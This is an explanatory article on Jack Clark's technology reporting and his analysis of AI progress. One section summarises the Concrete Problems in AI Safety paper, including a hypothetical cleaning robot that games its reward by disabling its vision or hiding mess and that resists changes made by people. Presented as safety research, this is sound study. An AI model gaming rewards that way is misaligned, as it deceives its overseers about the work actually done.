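# Jack Clark's reporting on artificial intelligence at The Register and Bloomberg, and his move to OpenAI

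## Who was Jack Clark as a reporter, and what did he cover at The Register?

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Before working at AI companies, he was a technology reporter in San Francisco. He wrote for The Register, a British technology news site, from about January 2013, and for the financial news agency Bloomberg from August 2014. In August 2016 he left journalism for OpenAI, then a non-profit AI research company, where he later became policy director.

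### The dates

The firmest dates come from two short notices by Chris Roush of Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. *Bloomberg hires Clark for San Fran bureau* (Roush, 2014) reported on 4 August 2014 that Bloomberg had hired Clark after 19 months at The Register, so he started there in or around January 2013. Before that he had worked for ZDNet, another technology news site, and as a freelance reporter. He had a degree in English literature from the University of East Anglia.

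Bloomberg hired Clark to replace a reporter who had moved to Germany. The job was to cover enterprise technology, not AI, which meant writing about companies that sell computing to other companies: Oracle, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Salesforce. At some point he took over the Google beat from a colleague, Brian Womack, according to an undated Bloomberg memo in Adweek. By August 2016 he was covering Google, AI and Amazon Web Services, according to Business Insider's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving to join Elon Musk's $1 billion* (2016).

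Accounts of his exit differ slightly. Business Insider reported that he was about to leave Bloomberg and would join OpenAI within a few weeks. Roush (2016), in *Ex-Bloomberg reporter joins artificial intelligence company*, wrote on 16 August that Clark had left Bloomberg the week before and had already joined OpenAI. The accounts are compatible if he stopped work at Bloomberg in the week of 8 August, announced the new job on 16 August, and started some weeks later. Clark's stated plan to study machine learning and drive tractors in England before starting supports that order.

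### Neural networks, and the machines that trained them

A neural network is a program that learns a task by adjusting many numerical connections to fit examples, instead of following hand-written rules. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. It is a branch of machine learning, the techniques that let computers improve at a task with experience.

Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto researcher, used pictures of birds to explain the layers of a neural network in Fortune's *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (2016). The first layer responds to small edges, where dark pixels meet bright ones. The next responds to corners where two edges join, such as one that might be the angle of a beak. A higher layer responds to edges arranged in a circle, which might be a head, and a unit at the top responds to birds. When the top layer gives the wrong answer during training,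 the error passes back down and the connections below shift slightly to improve the result.

The idea was old by the time Clark joined The Register. Hinton and two colleagues had published a method for the correction step in 1986. Researchers had lacked enough computing power and labelled data, but by 2012 they had both. In October of that year, two of Hinton's students won ImageNet, an annual contest in recognising objects in photographs, with almost twice the accuracy of the nearest competitor. Fortune dates the industry's hiring race from that result. Google went from two deep-learning projects in 2012 to more than 1,000 by the autumn of 2016.

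At The Register, Clark nominally covered distributed systems, which are software that runs across many computers at once, as in cloud services and large data centres. Such software is hard to build because, among thousands of machines, some are always failing. Dean (2013), a set of slides by the Google engineer Jeff Dean, listed what it has to do. It must keep data available and run large computations without making the programmer deal with broken machines. Google's file system kept data available by splitting each file into chunks, typically of 64 megabytes, and storing copies of each chunk on several machines, usually three.

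Dean's work also makes the two subjects hard to separate. In June 2012 a team he led with Andrew Ng of Stanford published what people came to call the cat experiment. They built a neural network with more than a billion connections, spread it over 16,000 processors, and fed it unlabelled stills from 10 million YouTube videos. One part of the network came to respond to cats. On a test with 20,000 kinds of object, the system roughly doubled the best previous accuracy. The Taipei Times attributed the advance partly to the falling cost of computing and the huge clusters of machines in data centres, and added that Dean had helped design the software that lets Google split a program into many tasks and run them simultaneously.

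Some of the engineers who knew how to make thousands of computers work as one were also training the largest neural networks, on the same kind of hardware. A reporter who covered data centres therefore had a good chance of coming across neural networks early. He would also have encountered an ongoing disagreement about whether bigger machines were enough. In the Taipei Times report, Ng said it would be "fantastic" if running existing algorithms at larger scale were enough, but his gut feeling was that the right algorithm was still missing.

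### The Register

The Register dates from 1994 and covers information technology for the people who buy and maintain it. Its masthead motto is "Biting the hand that feeds IT". The Register's *Meet the man building an AI that mimics our neocortex* (2014) is a fair sample of the site's style. It refers to the site as El Reg, puts a passage on Boltzmann machines (a type of neural network) under the heading "Nuts and Boltzmann", and introduces Microsoft's voice assistant as a "wannabe Siri-beater". Clark's authorship of that feature is unconfirmed, so it is evidence only of the house style.

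The Register combined its jokes with a lot of arithmetic, aimed at readers with more than a casual interest in technology. In 2013 Clark's colleague Simon Sharwood worked out what Dropbox, the file-storage company, might be paying Amazon to hold its customers' files. At 3.7 cents a gigabyte, 5,000 terabytes would cost $189,440 a month, which 18,963 customers paying $9.99 each would cover. *I'm not the only one* (2013), a post on the blog of David Rosenthal, who works on digital preservation, quotes the calculation at length.

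Roush described Clark's beat as "data systems, cloud networks and computer systems". There is little evidence of what he actually wrote, and the useful part is secondhand, from Rosenthal's blog. A comment under the 2013 post mentions graphs in which Clark compared what the leading cloud providers charged for virtual machines, the simulated computers that their customers rent. The graphs tended to show prices converging on those of the market leader, Amazon. The other piece of evidence is an estimate of Amazon's cloud revenue, which can be checked against later disclosures.

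### The Amazon estimate

In early 2014 Amazon still did not disclose the size of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its business renting out computing and storage. It reported AWS sales under "Other", a line in its accounts that also included advertising and, as VentureBeat's *Amazon cloud revenue growth appears to have slowed* noted, credit card agreements. Reporters and analysts who wanted a figure for AWS had to guess its share of that line.

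Amazon published its results for the last quarter of 2013 on 30 January 2014. That day, in *Amazon's Q4 2013 Results*, Rosenthal (2014) wrote that Clark estimated the cloud business had "put over a billion dollars on the bottom line" in the quarter. Rosenthal called this sum profit and used it to support his view that cloud storage was overpriced for steady, long-term use.

Clark almost certainly meant revenue. Amazon (2014) reported sales of $1,170 million for its North American "Other" line, which included all of AWS. A billion dollars of profit would have required a margin of at least 85 per cent, and Amazon as a whole made an operating profit of only $510 million that quarter. The passage Rosenthal quoted from Clark's article also suggests sales, because it compares Amazon's figure with Microsoft's claim that its Azure cloud was a billion-dollar business on an annual basis, and adds that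 Google does not break out its cloud revenue. The mistake appears to be Rosenthal's, but it is an easy one to make because the same passage uses "earnings" for the figure from Rackspace, a smaller cloud company.

Amazon's own figures make it possible to check the estimate. In January 2015 the company announced that it would start reporting AWS separately, a change that Fortune's *We'll soon know more about Amazon's cloud business than ever before* (2015) welcomed on behalf of investors. Amazon published the first figures that April. *Amazon.com Breaks Out AWS Cloud Revenues for First Time in Q1 Report* (Davis, 2015) shows that Amazon (2015) gave only a full-year total for 2013, but gave sales for every quarter of 2014 and their growth over the same quarter of 2013. Dividing each 2014 quarter's sales by one plus its growth rate gives the sales for the same quarter of 2013.

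| Quarter | AWS sales in 2014 | Growth on 2013 | Implied AWS sales in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,050m | 69% | $621m |
| Second | $1,005m | 43% | $703m |
| Third | $1,169m | 43% | $817m |
| Fourth | $1,420m | 47% | $966m |

The last column adds up to $3,107 million, and Amazon's own total for 2013 was $3,108 million, so the method works. The true figure for Clark's quarter was about $966 million, so "over a billion" was a little high. The error is about 3.5 per cent if he meant barely more than a billion, and 21 per cent if he credited the whole $1,170 million to AWS. Rosenthal's excerpt doesn't show which he did.

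A closer estimate was possible at the time. Analysts at Technology Business Research had put AWS at 84 per cent of the "Other" line for the previous quarter, according to DevX's *Amazon Web Services Revenue Continues to Climb*. The same share of $1,170 million is $983 million, less than 2 per cent above the actual figure of $966 million. Clark's comparison still holds with the actual figure, which is almost nine times the $108.4 million he gave for Rackspace's public cloud and nearly four times what Microsoft would take in per quarter at a billion dollars a year. The 2015 figures also rule out the profit reading, since AWS's operating profit for the whole of 2013 was $673 million.

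This single estimate, known through one blogger's excerpt, isn't enough to judge his accuracy in general. In this case, though, he estimated a number that the company would not disclose and got the scale right.

### "The world's only" reporter

According to a biography from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre where he was a fellow, Clark was the world's only distributed systems reporter while at The Register and "the world's only neural network reporter" while at Bloomberg.

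The distributed systems half of the claim is hard to defend if taken literally. Sharwood and Paul Kunert also wrote about cloud computing at The Register, and Cade Metz wrote at Wired about when renting cloud computers makes economic sense. Greene (2013) profiled the head of AWS in *Andy Jassy steers fast-growing Web unit for Amazon* and cited an analyst's estimate that the unit was bringing in $3 billion a year. VentureBeat covered the same quarterly results as Clark but focused on a slowdown in growth. Articles on cloud prices and revenues may not count if a distributed systems reporter is someone who explains the software, but by that standard the two pieces by Clark described above don't qualify either.

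Other reporters also covered neural networks. On 29 December 2013 the New York Times ran a front-page article by John Markoff about brainlike computers, which the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha reposted a few days later (Modha (2014), in *Brainlike Computers, Learning From Experience*). The journal Nature published a news feature on deep learning on 9 January 2014 (Jones (2014), in *The Learning Machines*). That month the technology site Re/code cited an anonymous source who compared Google's AI hiring to the Manhattan Project, and The Register picked up the report in March.

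The claim is about Clark's time at Bloomberg, but all of those articles appeared before he arrived there in August 2014, and Fortune's long feature on deep learning ran in an issue dated October 2016, after he had left. They show that other journalists covered the subject before and after his Bloomberg years. Some probably kept covering it in between, but these articles alone don't prove it. The evidence for Wired is weaker still, since Metz's piece was about the cloud and not about neural networks.

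The line could also be read more narrowly, to mean that Clark was the only reporter anywhere covering neural networks full time. Nobody seems to have counted, so this is difficult to test, but it fits poorly with descriptions from the time, in which he also covered Google and Amazon Web Services. His other biographies are more modest. *About*, on Clark's own website, calls him a technical journalist who wrote about distributed systems, quantum computers and AI research. O'Reilly's *Jack Clark* says he covered AI for Bloomberg and distributed systems for The Register, and ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark* mentions supercomputers and neural networks; neither says "only". The CSET line is probably best read as a somewhat humorous boast about a specialism that was unusual for a reporter but not unique to him.

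## What did he report about AI at Bloomberg?

By late 2015 Clark was writing regularly about machine learning for Bloomberg. His report on RankBrain, a machine-learning system in Google's search engine, is the easiest of his AI stories to check, because Google kept answering questions about the system for years.

### RankBrain

Clark (2015), in *Google Turns Web Search Over to Artificial Intelligence Machines*, reported that for some months Google's RankBrain system had been interpreting a "very large fraction" of the searches people typed in. His main source was Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist at Google. Bloomberg published the story on 26 October 2015, and the trade site Claims Journal reprinted it under Clark's byline the next day. *Meet RankBrain*, an article on the search marketing news site Search Engine Land, credited Bloomberg with breaking the story.

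Google ranks pages using hundreds of "signals", such as the words on a page and the links that point to it. Long before RankBrain, its search engine could match the words in a query with related ones, such as "shoe" with "shoes", or "sneakers" with "running shoes". But this mostly depended on people compiling lists of word forms and synonyms, as Danny Sullivan explained in Search Engine Land's *FAQ*. Corrado told Clark that the signals other than RankBrain all came from the insights of human specialists, and that "there's no learning" in them.

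RankBrain turns words and phrases into vectors, which are lists of numbers that work like map coordinates but are much longer. In systems of this kind, training adjusts the numbers until words that appear in similar contexts sit close together. When someone types a phrase that is new to the system, it can use familiar phrases nearby to select results. Google referred Sullivan to one of its earlier systems, which had learned the concept of capital cities just by scanning news articles.

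Clark's example of a difficult query was "What's the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain?" "Consumer" usually means a shopper, but in biology it means an animal that eats other living things. Sullivan suggested that RankBrain might connect this question with a shorter, more common one, such as "top level of the food chain", for which Google already knows what people want. He stressed that this was only an illustration and that he did not know whether RankBrain made that connection. Google used the same query years later in *How AI powers great search results*, where it gave the answer "apex predator" and described RankBrain as the first deep learning system in Search.

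Corrado also supplied the story's main figures. Google had never seen 15 percent of each day's queries before, which Sullivan worked out as 450 million out of three billion. RankBrain had become the third most important signal in ranking results within a few months of its launch. Clark's figure of "millions of queries a second" can't be right, though, because three billion a day is about 35,000 a second. Even if the real volume was double that, his figure was more than ten times too high.

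### The 80 percent test

Clark reported that Google asked some of its search engineers to look at a set of pages and guess which one its search technology would rank first. The engineers guessed correctly 70 percent of the time, and RankBrain did so 80 percent of the time.

This measured how well each could predict Google's own ranking, so if Google ranked a poor page first, the poor page was the "correct" guess. A member of WebmasterWorld, a forum for people who run websites, pointed this out about a week later in the thread *Google Search Powered by Artificial Intelligence, RankBrain* (2015). The test may also have been partly circular, since RankBrain was already contributing to Google's rankings by then. Clark did not report whether the ranking used in the test included RankBrain, or how many queries and engineers the test involved.

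Clark described the task accurately, but he introduced it by writing that RankBrain was "living up to its AI hype" and followed it with "Typical Google users agree". That framing encourages a stronger reading, and other writers adopted one. Page One Power, a search marketing company, wrote that RankBrain had beaten the engineers at guessing which pages would be best for searchers. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* also described RankBrain as "better at ranking Web pages".

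Corrado told Clark that in Google's experiments, switching RankBrain off hurt users as much as leaving out half the pages on Wikipedia would. He gave no measurements to support this.

### Was it publicity for Google?

Page One Power asked whether the announcement was a "PR stunt". Google had usually announced changes to search through specialist sites or its own staff, but this time it had gone to a business news agency. Clark's story opened with Google's earnings call from the week before, on which executives had praised machine learning. Page One Power thought Google was trying to impress investors and the public, but it also thought RankBrain was a significant development.

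The complaint is partly justified. Clark quoted only two people in the story, and both worked for Google. They were Corrado and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whose remarks came from the earnings call. Clark asked Microsoft about its Bing search engine, but Microsoft declined to go into detail. No outside researcher commented on whether Google's claims were plausible.

On the other hand, Google stood by the claims when specialists questioned them. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Gary Illyes, who dealt with website owners for Google, confirmed within a day that the system had launched months earlier. Google then confirmed to Sullivan the name, the 15 percent figure and the third place among signals, and added that the gradual rollout had begun in early 2015. In March 2016 another Google employee, Andrey Lipattsev, said the other two leading signals were content and links, according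 to Search Engine Land's *Now we know*. By June, Jeff Dean was describing RankBrain as "involved in every query", in remarks to the technology publication Backchannel that were quoted in Search Engine Land's *Google uses RankBrain for every search, impacts rankings of "lots" of them*. This wider use makes it less likely that Google had exaggerated the system for publicity, since a company would probably not extend a useless system to all of its searches.

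But all of this confirmation came from Google, and outsiders had little success checking it. Google told Sullivan that RankBrain favoured different results in Australia and the United States for "How many tablespoons in a cup?", because the measures differ. He tried both versions of the site and saw little difference. He also put the food-chain question to Bing, which answered it well. In August 2016 Google's AI researchers took questions from the public but would not discuss RankBrain, and Dean explained that Google did not necessarily publish details of its search ranking work. Search Engine Roundtable went through all 742 comments looking for more (*The AMA With Google Brain Team Teaches Us Google Won't Talk About*, 2016). Clark's figures are therefore good evidence of what Google believed about its system, but weaker evidence of how well it worked.

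Clark's explanation of the mechanism was also incomplete. He concentrated on how RankBrain uses vectors to interpret words and did not cover how it predicts clicks. Sullivan at first doubted that it was a ranking signal at all. Illyes took nearly the opposite view in June 2016, saying in Bruce Clay's *Ask Google Anything* that RankBrain was less about understanding the query than about scoring the results. In 2019 he added that it uses past searches to predict which result people will click on when a query is new, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Gary Illyes* (2019) reported. He called RankBrain "PR-sexy" but also credited it with rescuing Google many times when older software made mistakes such as ignoring the word "not" in a query.

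Clark tried to clear up misunderstandings on Twitter. He explained that Google retrained RankBrain periodically rather than having it learn continuously from each search. Some readers also thought RankBrain handled only the 15 percent of queries that were new. In a tweet that the Japanese site ASCII.jp reproduced, Clark said Google used RankBrain on a very large fraction of all queries and that it was particularly good with new ones. Search Engine Land corrected its first report on this point, although its later FAQ still put RankBrain's share at 15 percent or less.

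### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

In June 2016 Bloomberg covered a paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. Clark probably wrote the story, since he covered both Google and AI, but his byline is unconfirmed. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, listed Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review in its newsletter as news outlets that had reported on the paper.

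The paper came from researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that results from poor design. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
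- Reward hacking: its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision or covers the mess up.
- Scalable oversight: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't stop to ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping, and one of them involves a wet mop and an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: it learned to clean in an office, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

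These are harder to fix than they may look. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but there are too many breakable things to list. Penalising every change to the room seems more general, but a robot trained this way would also try to prevent changes that have nothing to do with it, including those made by people. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

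Much public discussion of AI risk at the time was about superintelligent machines and the end of humanity. *Google's Top 5 AI Safety Concerns* (Crowe, 2016) referred to "doom-and-gloom conversations" about the future of the human race. Amodei and colleagues argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which often led to vague speculation. Olah (2016) made the same case in Google's announcement of their paper, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and called the problems "minor issues today" that would matter more in future systems.

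Many journalists used this framing, so a calm story about a cleaning robot would not have set Bloomberg apart. Robohub, a robotics site, ran the headline *Forget Doomsday AI—Google Is Worried about Housekeeping Bots Gone Bad* (2016). CIOL's *Google researching on how to build an honest robot* explained some of the proposed remedies, such as pairing a robot with a "human buddy" and adding "trip wires" that warn people when it departs from its routine. The calmer tone also suited Google. A week after the paper came out, Crowe wrote another article for The Robot Report, about a Fortune op-ed titled "Let's Stop Freaking Out About Artificial Intelligence".

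Amodei and colleagues expected the same problems to become more serious as AI systems gained autonomy and began to control things like industrial processes, so the paper did not dismiss the larger fears. MIRI, which took the extreme scenarios seriously, called the paper's proposals "very promising".

### The "Sea of Dudes"

Clark is confirmed as the author of another story from June 2016, *Artificial Intelligence Has a 'Sea of Dudes' Problem*, about the shortage of women in AI research. The title comes from Margaret Mitchell, then a researcher at Microsoft, who told him, "I call it a sea of dudes." She was the only female researcher in her group and estimated that in five years she had worked with around ten women and hundreds of men.

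Clark also obtained data from the organisers of NIPS, the main annual neural-network conference, showing that women made up 13.7 percent of attendees in 2015. GenderAvenger's *#GoodRead* recommended the article and quoted this figure alongside one from a talk by the philanthropist Melinda Gates, who said that women were 17 percent of computer science graduates, down from a peak of 37 percent. One conference can't represent a whole field, but NIPS was one of the largest, and attendance records are better evidence than one person's memory of her colleagues.

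Clark then argued that the imbalance affects the technology, because what a neural network learns depends on which examples people collect for it. He gave the example of speech recognition software trained only on formal British English, which would struggle with the slang of an American inner city. He wrote that if only men teach the machines, the machines will have a narrow and "possibly" biased view of the world.

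The speech example supports the argument's claim that narrow data makes a narrow system, but not its claim that teams of men collect narrower data than mixed teams do. Mitchell made a slightly different argument that doesn't depend on data. She believed that gender affects which questions researchers think to ask.

Some responses went further than the article. Scherer (2016), in *The Challenge of Diversity in the AI World*, inverted Clark's figure, reporting that 86.3 percent of attendees were male. He suspected that the lack of diversity had shaped the field's whole idea of intelligence, a problem that better data sets would not correct, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong. The blogger Patrick Durusau accepted the case for mixed teams but thought they would only change the bias, because somebody always has to decide which answers count as correct. Scherer also pointed to Kate Crawford's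 New York Times column from the same week, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016), which began with warnings from Elon Musk and others about a threat to humanity and then turned to discrimination that AI might already be causing.

The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist* later described Mitchell's work building a group for "ethical A.I." at Google and said she had "grabbed attention" with her remark to Bloomberg.

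### Memory, images and robots

When OpenAI announced that it had hired Clark, it mentioned his writing on diversity in AI, memory networks, image generation and reinforcement learning for robots. It didn't give the headlines, so it is hard to say which articles it meant.

Memory networks came from Facebook. In *Memory Networks*, Weston, Chopra and Bordes (2014) joined a learning system to a long-term memory it could read from and write to. They tested it on answering questions, using the memory as a store of facts that could be updated. Image generation means training a network to produce new pictures, whereas the systems in the ImageNet contest only labelled existing ones.

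Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score or reward. The confirmed Clark story closest to this subject is *Google Cuts Its Giant Electricity Bill With DeepMind-Powered AI*, for which he interviewed Demis Hassabis in July 2016. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind had earlier built software that taught itself to play Atari video games. Hassabis told Clark that a similar technique now controlled about 120 variables in Google's data centres, including fans and cooling systems. The system was scored on efficiency and had cut power use by several percentage points.

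Clark had started out reporting on data centres, so this was a natural story for him, and he used outside figures to estimate what the saving was worth. His estimate was too generous. In the version that Data Center Knowledge (2016) republished, he wrote that a 10 percent saving could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars over multiple years. He gave Google's 2014 electricity use as about 4.4 million megawatt-hours and the typical price as $25 to $40 per megawatt-hour, which makes a yearly bill of $110 million to $176 million. Ten percent of that is $11 million to $18 million, so even at the higher price Google would need more than 11 years to save $200 million, though growing consumption or higher prices would shorten that time. His opening line said that Google had "just paid for part of its acquisition of DeepMind", but the saving covered only a small part, since DeepMind had cost more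 than $600 million.

### Access to Google

Clark's usual method was to find a researcher who had built something and get that person to explain it on the record. It worked well for technical subjects, and he could often point readers to a published paper. But a great many of the researchers worked for Google. The Indian broadcaster NDTV tagged seven Bloomberg stories from December 2015 to July 2016 with his name, and six of the seven headlines mention Google. (Only one of them, about a Taliban smartphone app, displays his byline, so the list is a rough guide.)

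Some of this was his job, since he covered Google. Not all the stories were flattering. In one on NDTV's list, he reported that rivals feared Google would dominate the basic tools for building AI. In another, he explained that Google wanted to sell its robotics group Boston Dynamics because software is much easier to develop and test than hardware. His access also let him put awkward questions to people who could answer them. In an interview excerpted by the blog Afflictor, he asked Hassabis whether DeepMind would donate a superintelligence to the United Nations. Hassabis replied that control of the technology should ultimately "belong to the world", but admitted that it was tricky to work out how to arrange this.

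The method's weakness is clearest when only the company knows the facts, as with RankBrain. But Clark could also work without a company's help, as he did in an October 2015 story for Bloomberg Businessweek. In it, he argued that secrecy was holding back Apple's AI research and putting off people it wanted to hire. He noted that Google, Microsoft and IBM had all presented papers at the previous year's NIPS conference and that Apple had not, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's extreme secrecy retarding its artificial intelligence work* (2015), which anyone could check against the conference programme. His sources also said that Apple's AI staff had orders to lock their offices whenever they left and knew little about what similar teams were doing, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's secrecy hampering AI development, report says*.

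Apple changed course in December 2016, when its researchers published a paper on using computer-generated pictures to train image recognition. Fortune (2016) noted that the company had previously banned them from publishing. Scientists had long criticised the ban, so Clark's article was at most one of several sources of pressure.

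## How did he judge the pace of AI progress, and was he right?

Clark judged the pace of AI progress by reading research papers and plotting their test results over time. The curves convinced him that AI was improving fast and would continue to. He was right about that, although several of the changes he predicted took longer than he expected.

### Reading papers and drawing graphs

Most descriptions of this method date from long afterwards. In June 2026 Clark told a Bloomberg podcast that he had spent two years at Bloomberg printing AI papers at the company's expense and graphing the results, including computer vision and skill at Atari games (Odd Lots' *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). He said the graphs showed the beginning of an exponential curve wherever he looked. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, joked that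 he "became a worse journalist over time" because he was always printing and reading papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post their work.

His editor, Barr (2025), recalls the same habit in *An Employee Told Me He Was Quitting to Join OpenAI in 2016*. When Barr asked how to find better AI stories, Clark told him to "just read the research papers". Barr wrote this after Forbes had reported that Clark was about to become a billionaire, so he may have told the story more favourably in hindsight. He also quotes a conversation in which Clark confirms having written about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so Clark very probably wrote the Bloomberg story on that paper.

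Clark's work from the time is evidence of this habit. His blog posts of 2014 and 2015 link to the papers behind them, and one of his Bloomberg articles had six charts. But he may have been less certain then than he now remembers. In 2026 he said it "became obvious" to him that AI was a general-purpose technology at the very start of its development. In *Dreaming drones, an analysis of the pace of AI development* (Clark, 2016), written four months after he left Bloomberg, he treated AI's stage of development as an open question: it might be in its early days, in a period of rapid acceleration, or near the point where breakthroughs become rare. He thought development was speeding up "so far", and he asked readers to email him if they knew a good way to measure it.

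### The breakthrough year

*Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2015), the article with the charts, came out on 8 December 2015, as researchers gathered in Montreal for the NIPS conference. In it, Clark attributed the year's advances to cheaper and more powerful cloud computing, more data to learn from, and free or inexpensive software tools for researchers. Google had released one such tool, TensorFlow, the month before.

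His list of causes left out better methods. The ImageNet contest used the same photographs from 2012 to 2014, yet the winner's error rate fell from 16.4 percent to 6.7 percent, so extra data can't account for the improvement. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) separated the effects of data and methods in a harder task, finding every object in a picture. When one team retrained its 2013 system on the larger 2014 data set, its score rose from 22.6 to 26.3 out of 100. The team's improved 2014 method scored 32.0 on the same data. Cheap computing probably helped people find such methods, but it wasn't enough on its own.

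Some of the article's evidence was about how much companies used AI, not how well it worked. Clark wrote that Google had gone from sporadic use of deep learning in 2012 to "thousands of projects" in 2015. This figure probably came from a count of project directories containing files that describe a model, which Dean presented in *Large-Scale Deep Learning for Intelligent Computer Systems*. An abandoned experiment would count as much as a successful product. Fortune's later figure of more than 1,000 projects in autumn 2016 sounds lower, so the two figures may be counts of different things. Clark also cited CrowdFlower, which sold data to companies doing AI research and reported that demand was rising.

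### The ImageNet figures

His strongest evidence was image recognition. In the ImageNet test, a program sees a photo and picks five labels from a list of 1,000. It makes an error if the correct label is not among the five. The figures below are for the contest winners. Those up to 2014 come from Dean, and those for 2015 come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The last column is calculated from these figures.

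| Year | Winner's error rate | Fall from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 25.8% | |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.66% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 46% |

The 2011 winner mislabelled about 25.8 percent of photos and the 2015 winner about 3.6 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for a human labeller. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Microsoft researchers, reported 4.94 percent in February 2015, the first published error rate below the human one. Clark's "about 5 percent, roughly on par with a human being's performance" was therefore accurate, and a little cautious by the end of that year.

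Jeff Dean told Clark that progress was "actually speeding up". Proportional falls in the winning error rate did get larger after 2013, though three yearly changes are limited evidence. In percentage points, the biggest improvement was 9.4 in 2012, compared with 3.1 in 2015, but proportional falls are the fairer measure because a program with an error rate of 6.66 percent can't improve by nine points. Progress slowed over the next two years, with the error rate falling about 21 percent a year to 2.25 percent in 2017, after which the organisers retired the test.

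### What matching a person meant

The human score of 5.1 percent came from one person, whom Dean identifies as the researcher Andrej Karpathy. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, this labeller practised on 500 photos and then labelled 1,500 more, at about one a minute. A second person, who practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0 percent, which machines had already matched in 2013. But if a photo counts as correct when either person got it right, the human error rate drops to 2.4 percent on the 204 photos they both labelled. No contest winner had matched that by 2015.

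Even against the human score of 5.1 percent, the Microsoft result was a tie. That score came from a sample of 1,500 photos, so chance alone could move it by about a percentage point in either direction.

People and machines also made different mistakes. More than a third of the first labeller's errors involved telling similar species or breeds apart, in a test with over 120 kinds of dog. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, was much better at this, but about a fifth of its errors came from small or thin objects, such as the sunglasses on a standing person, which caused none of the human's errors. Microsoft's system got photos of letter openers wrong 49 percent of the time. Microsoft's researchers warned that their result did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

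So the tie showed that a program could sort a certain kind of photo about as well as a practised person, not that it could see as well as one. Clark fairly qualified his claim with "in tests", but he didn't mention that the human standard was set by one person.

A later study used a stricter test, with corrected labels and credit for any correct answer when a photo shows several things. The best human scored 97.4 percent on 1,000 photos, and *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that two recent models did better overall. People were still slightly ahead on objects, as opposed to animals and other organisms.

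### Did he just pick the rising curves?

A reporter who looks for progress will tend to chart whatever is improving, and so find acceleration everywhere. Russakovsky and colleagues report that between the start of the ImageNet contest and 2014, the error rate for labelling photos fell by a factor of 4.2. The error rate for both labelling an object and locating it in the photo fell by a factor of only 1.7, to 25.3 percent. If Clark had charted the second rate instead, 2015 would have looked less like a breakthrough year.

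Other people agreed with him at the time. Mallah (2015) wrote in *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015* that those in the field acknowledged progress was "accelerating year by year". Their agreement is only weak evidence that he was right, because they were looking at the same successes.

ImageNet was an obvious choice, which is a stronger defence of Clark's example. It was a major public contest with a record going back to 2010, and the organisers kept the test answers secret. The curve also kept falling after he wrote about it, which a lucky streak would not have done. By contrast, Clark said in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025) that self-driving cars had shown very promising growth followed by a "grinding slow pace". The objection that he picked ImageNet after seeing the results therefore weakens his evidence that progress was speeding up, but not his evidence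 that it was fast. His forecasts are a harder test, since he couldn't choose them in hindsight.

### Speech recognition

In December 2014 Clark repeated someone else's comparison, that speech recognition was where image recognition had been in 2011, just before it suddenly improved. In *Speech Recognition Is About To Get Frighteningly Good*, Clark (2014) expected voice-activated shopping assistants and devices that worked well in noisy places. One reason was that a new system from the Chinese search company Baidu had outperformed those of Apple, Google and Microsoft. Four days earlier Bloomberg had published his story "Speech Recognition Better Than a Human's Exists. You Just Can't Use It Yet".

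Accuracy did improve quickly. In 2016 Microsoft announced a system that transcribed a standard set of recordings with 94 percent accuracy, as good as professional transcribers, according to Scientific American. But the recordings were of strangers discussing an assigned topic. Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans* (2016) reported that Microsoft's system still performed badly in noisy places. The writer's family found Amazon's Alexa "competent, if inconsistent" in a crowded kitchen. *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved*, an essay from October 2017, pointed out that people also use context to understand speech, such as the speaker's face and the earlier conversation. The essay compared claims of human-level performance to judging a self-driving car by one sunny day without traffic. The 2014 headline was premature for ordinary conversation, even if some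 system had beaten people on a narrower test.

Transcripts of Clark's 2026 interview are a small example of the current state of AI. Software probably produced both the Odd Lots transcript used above and a second one by CEOInterviews.AI (2026). They agree on nearly all the substance, but in one Clark credits "Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6" with a rise in coding at Anthropic, and in the other he credits "Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.6". He almost certainly said that he printed "arXiv papers", but one transcript has "archival papers" and the other "archive paper".

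Clark had also predicted that computers would soon understand what people said to them. A reader objected that hearing words is not the same as understanding them, and that "Language cannot be learned from observing patterns in data." The first point was fair, but the second was wrong, because today's chatbots learned language from patterns in data. Clark didn't foresee this approach either. He expected companies to connect speech recognition to knowledge graphs, which are large databases of facts.

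### Machine-made art

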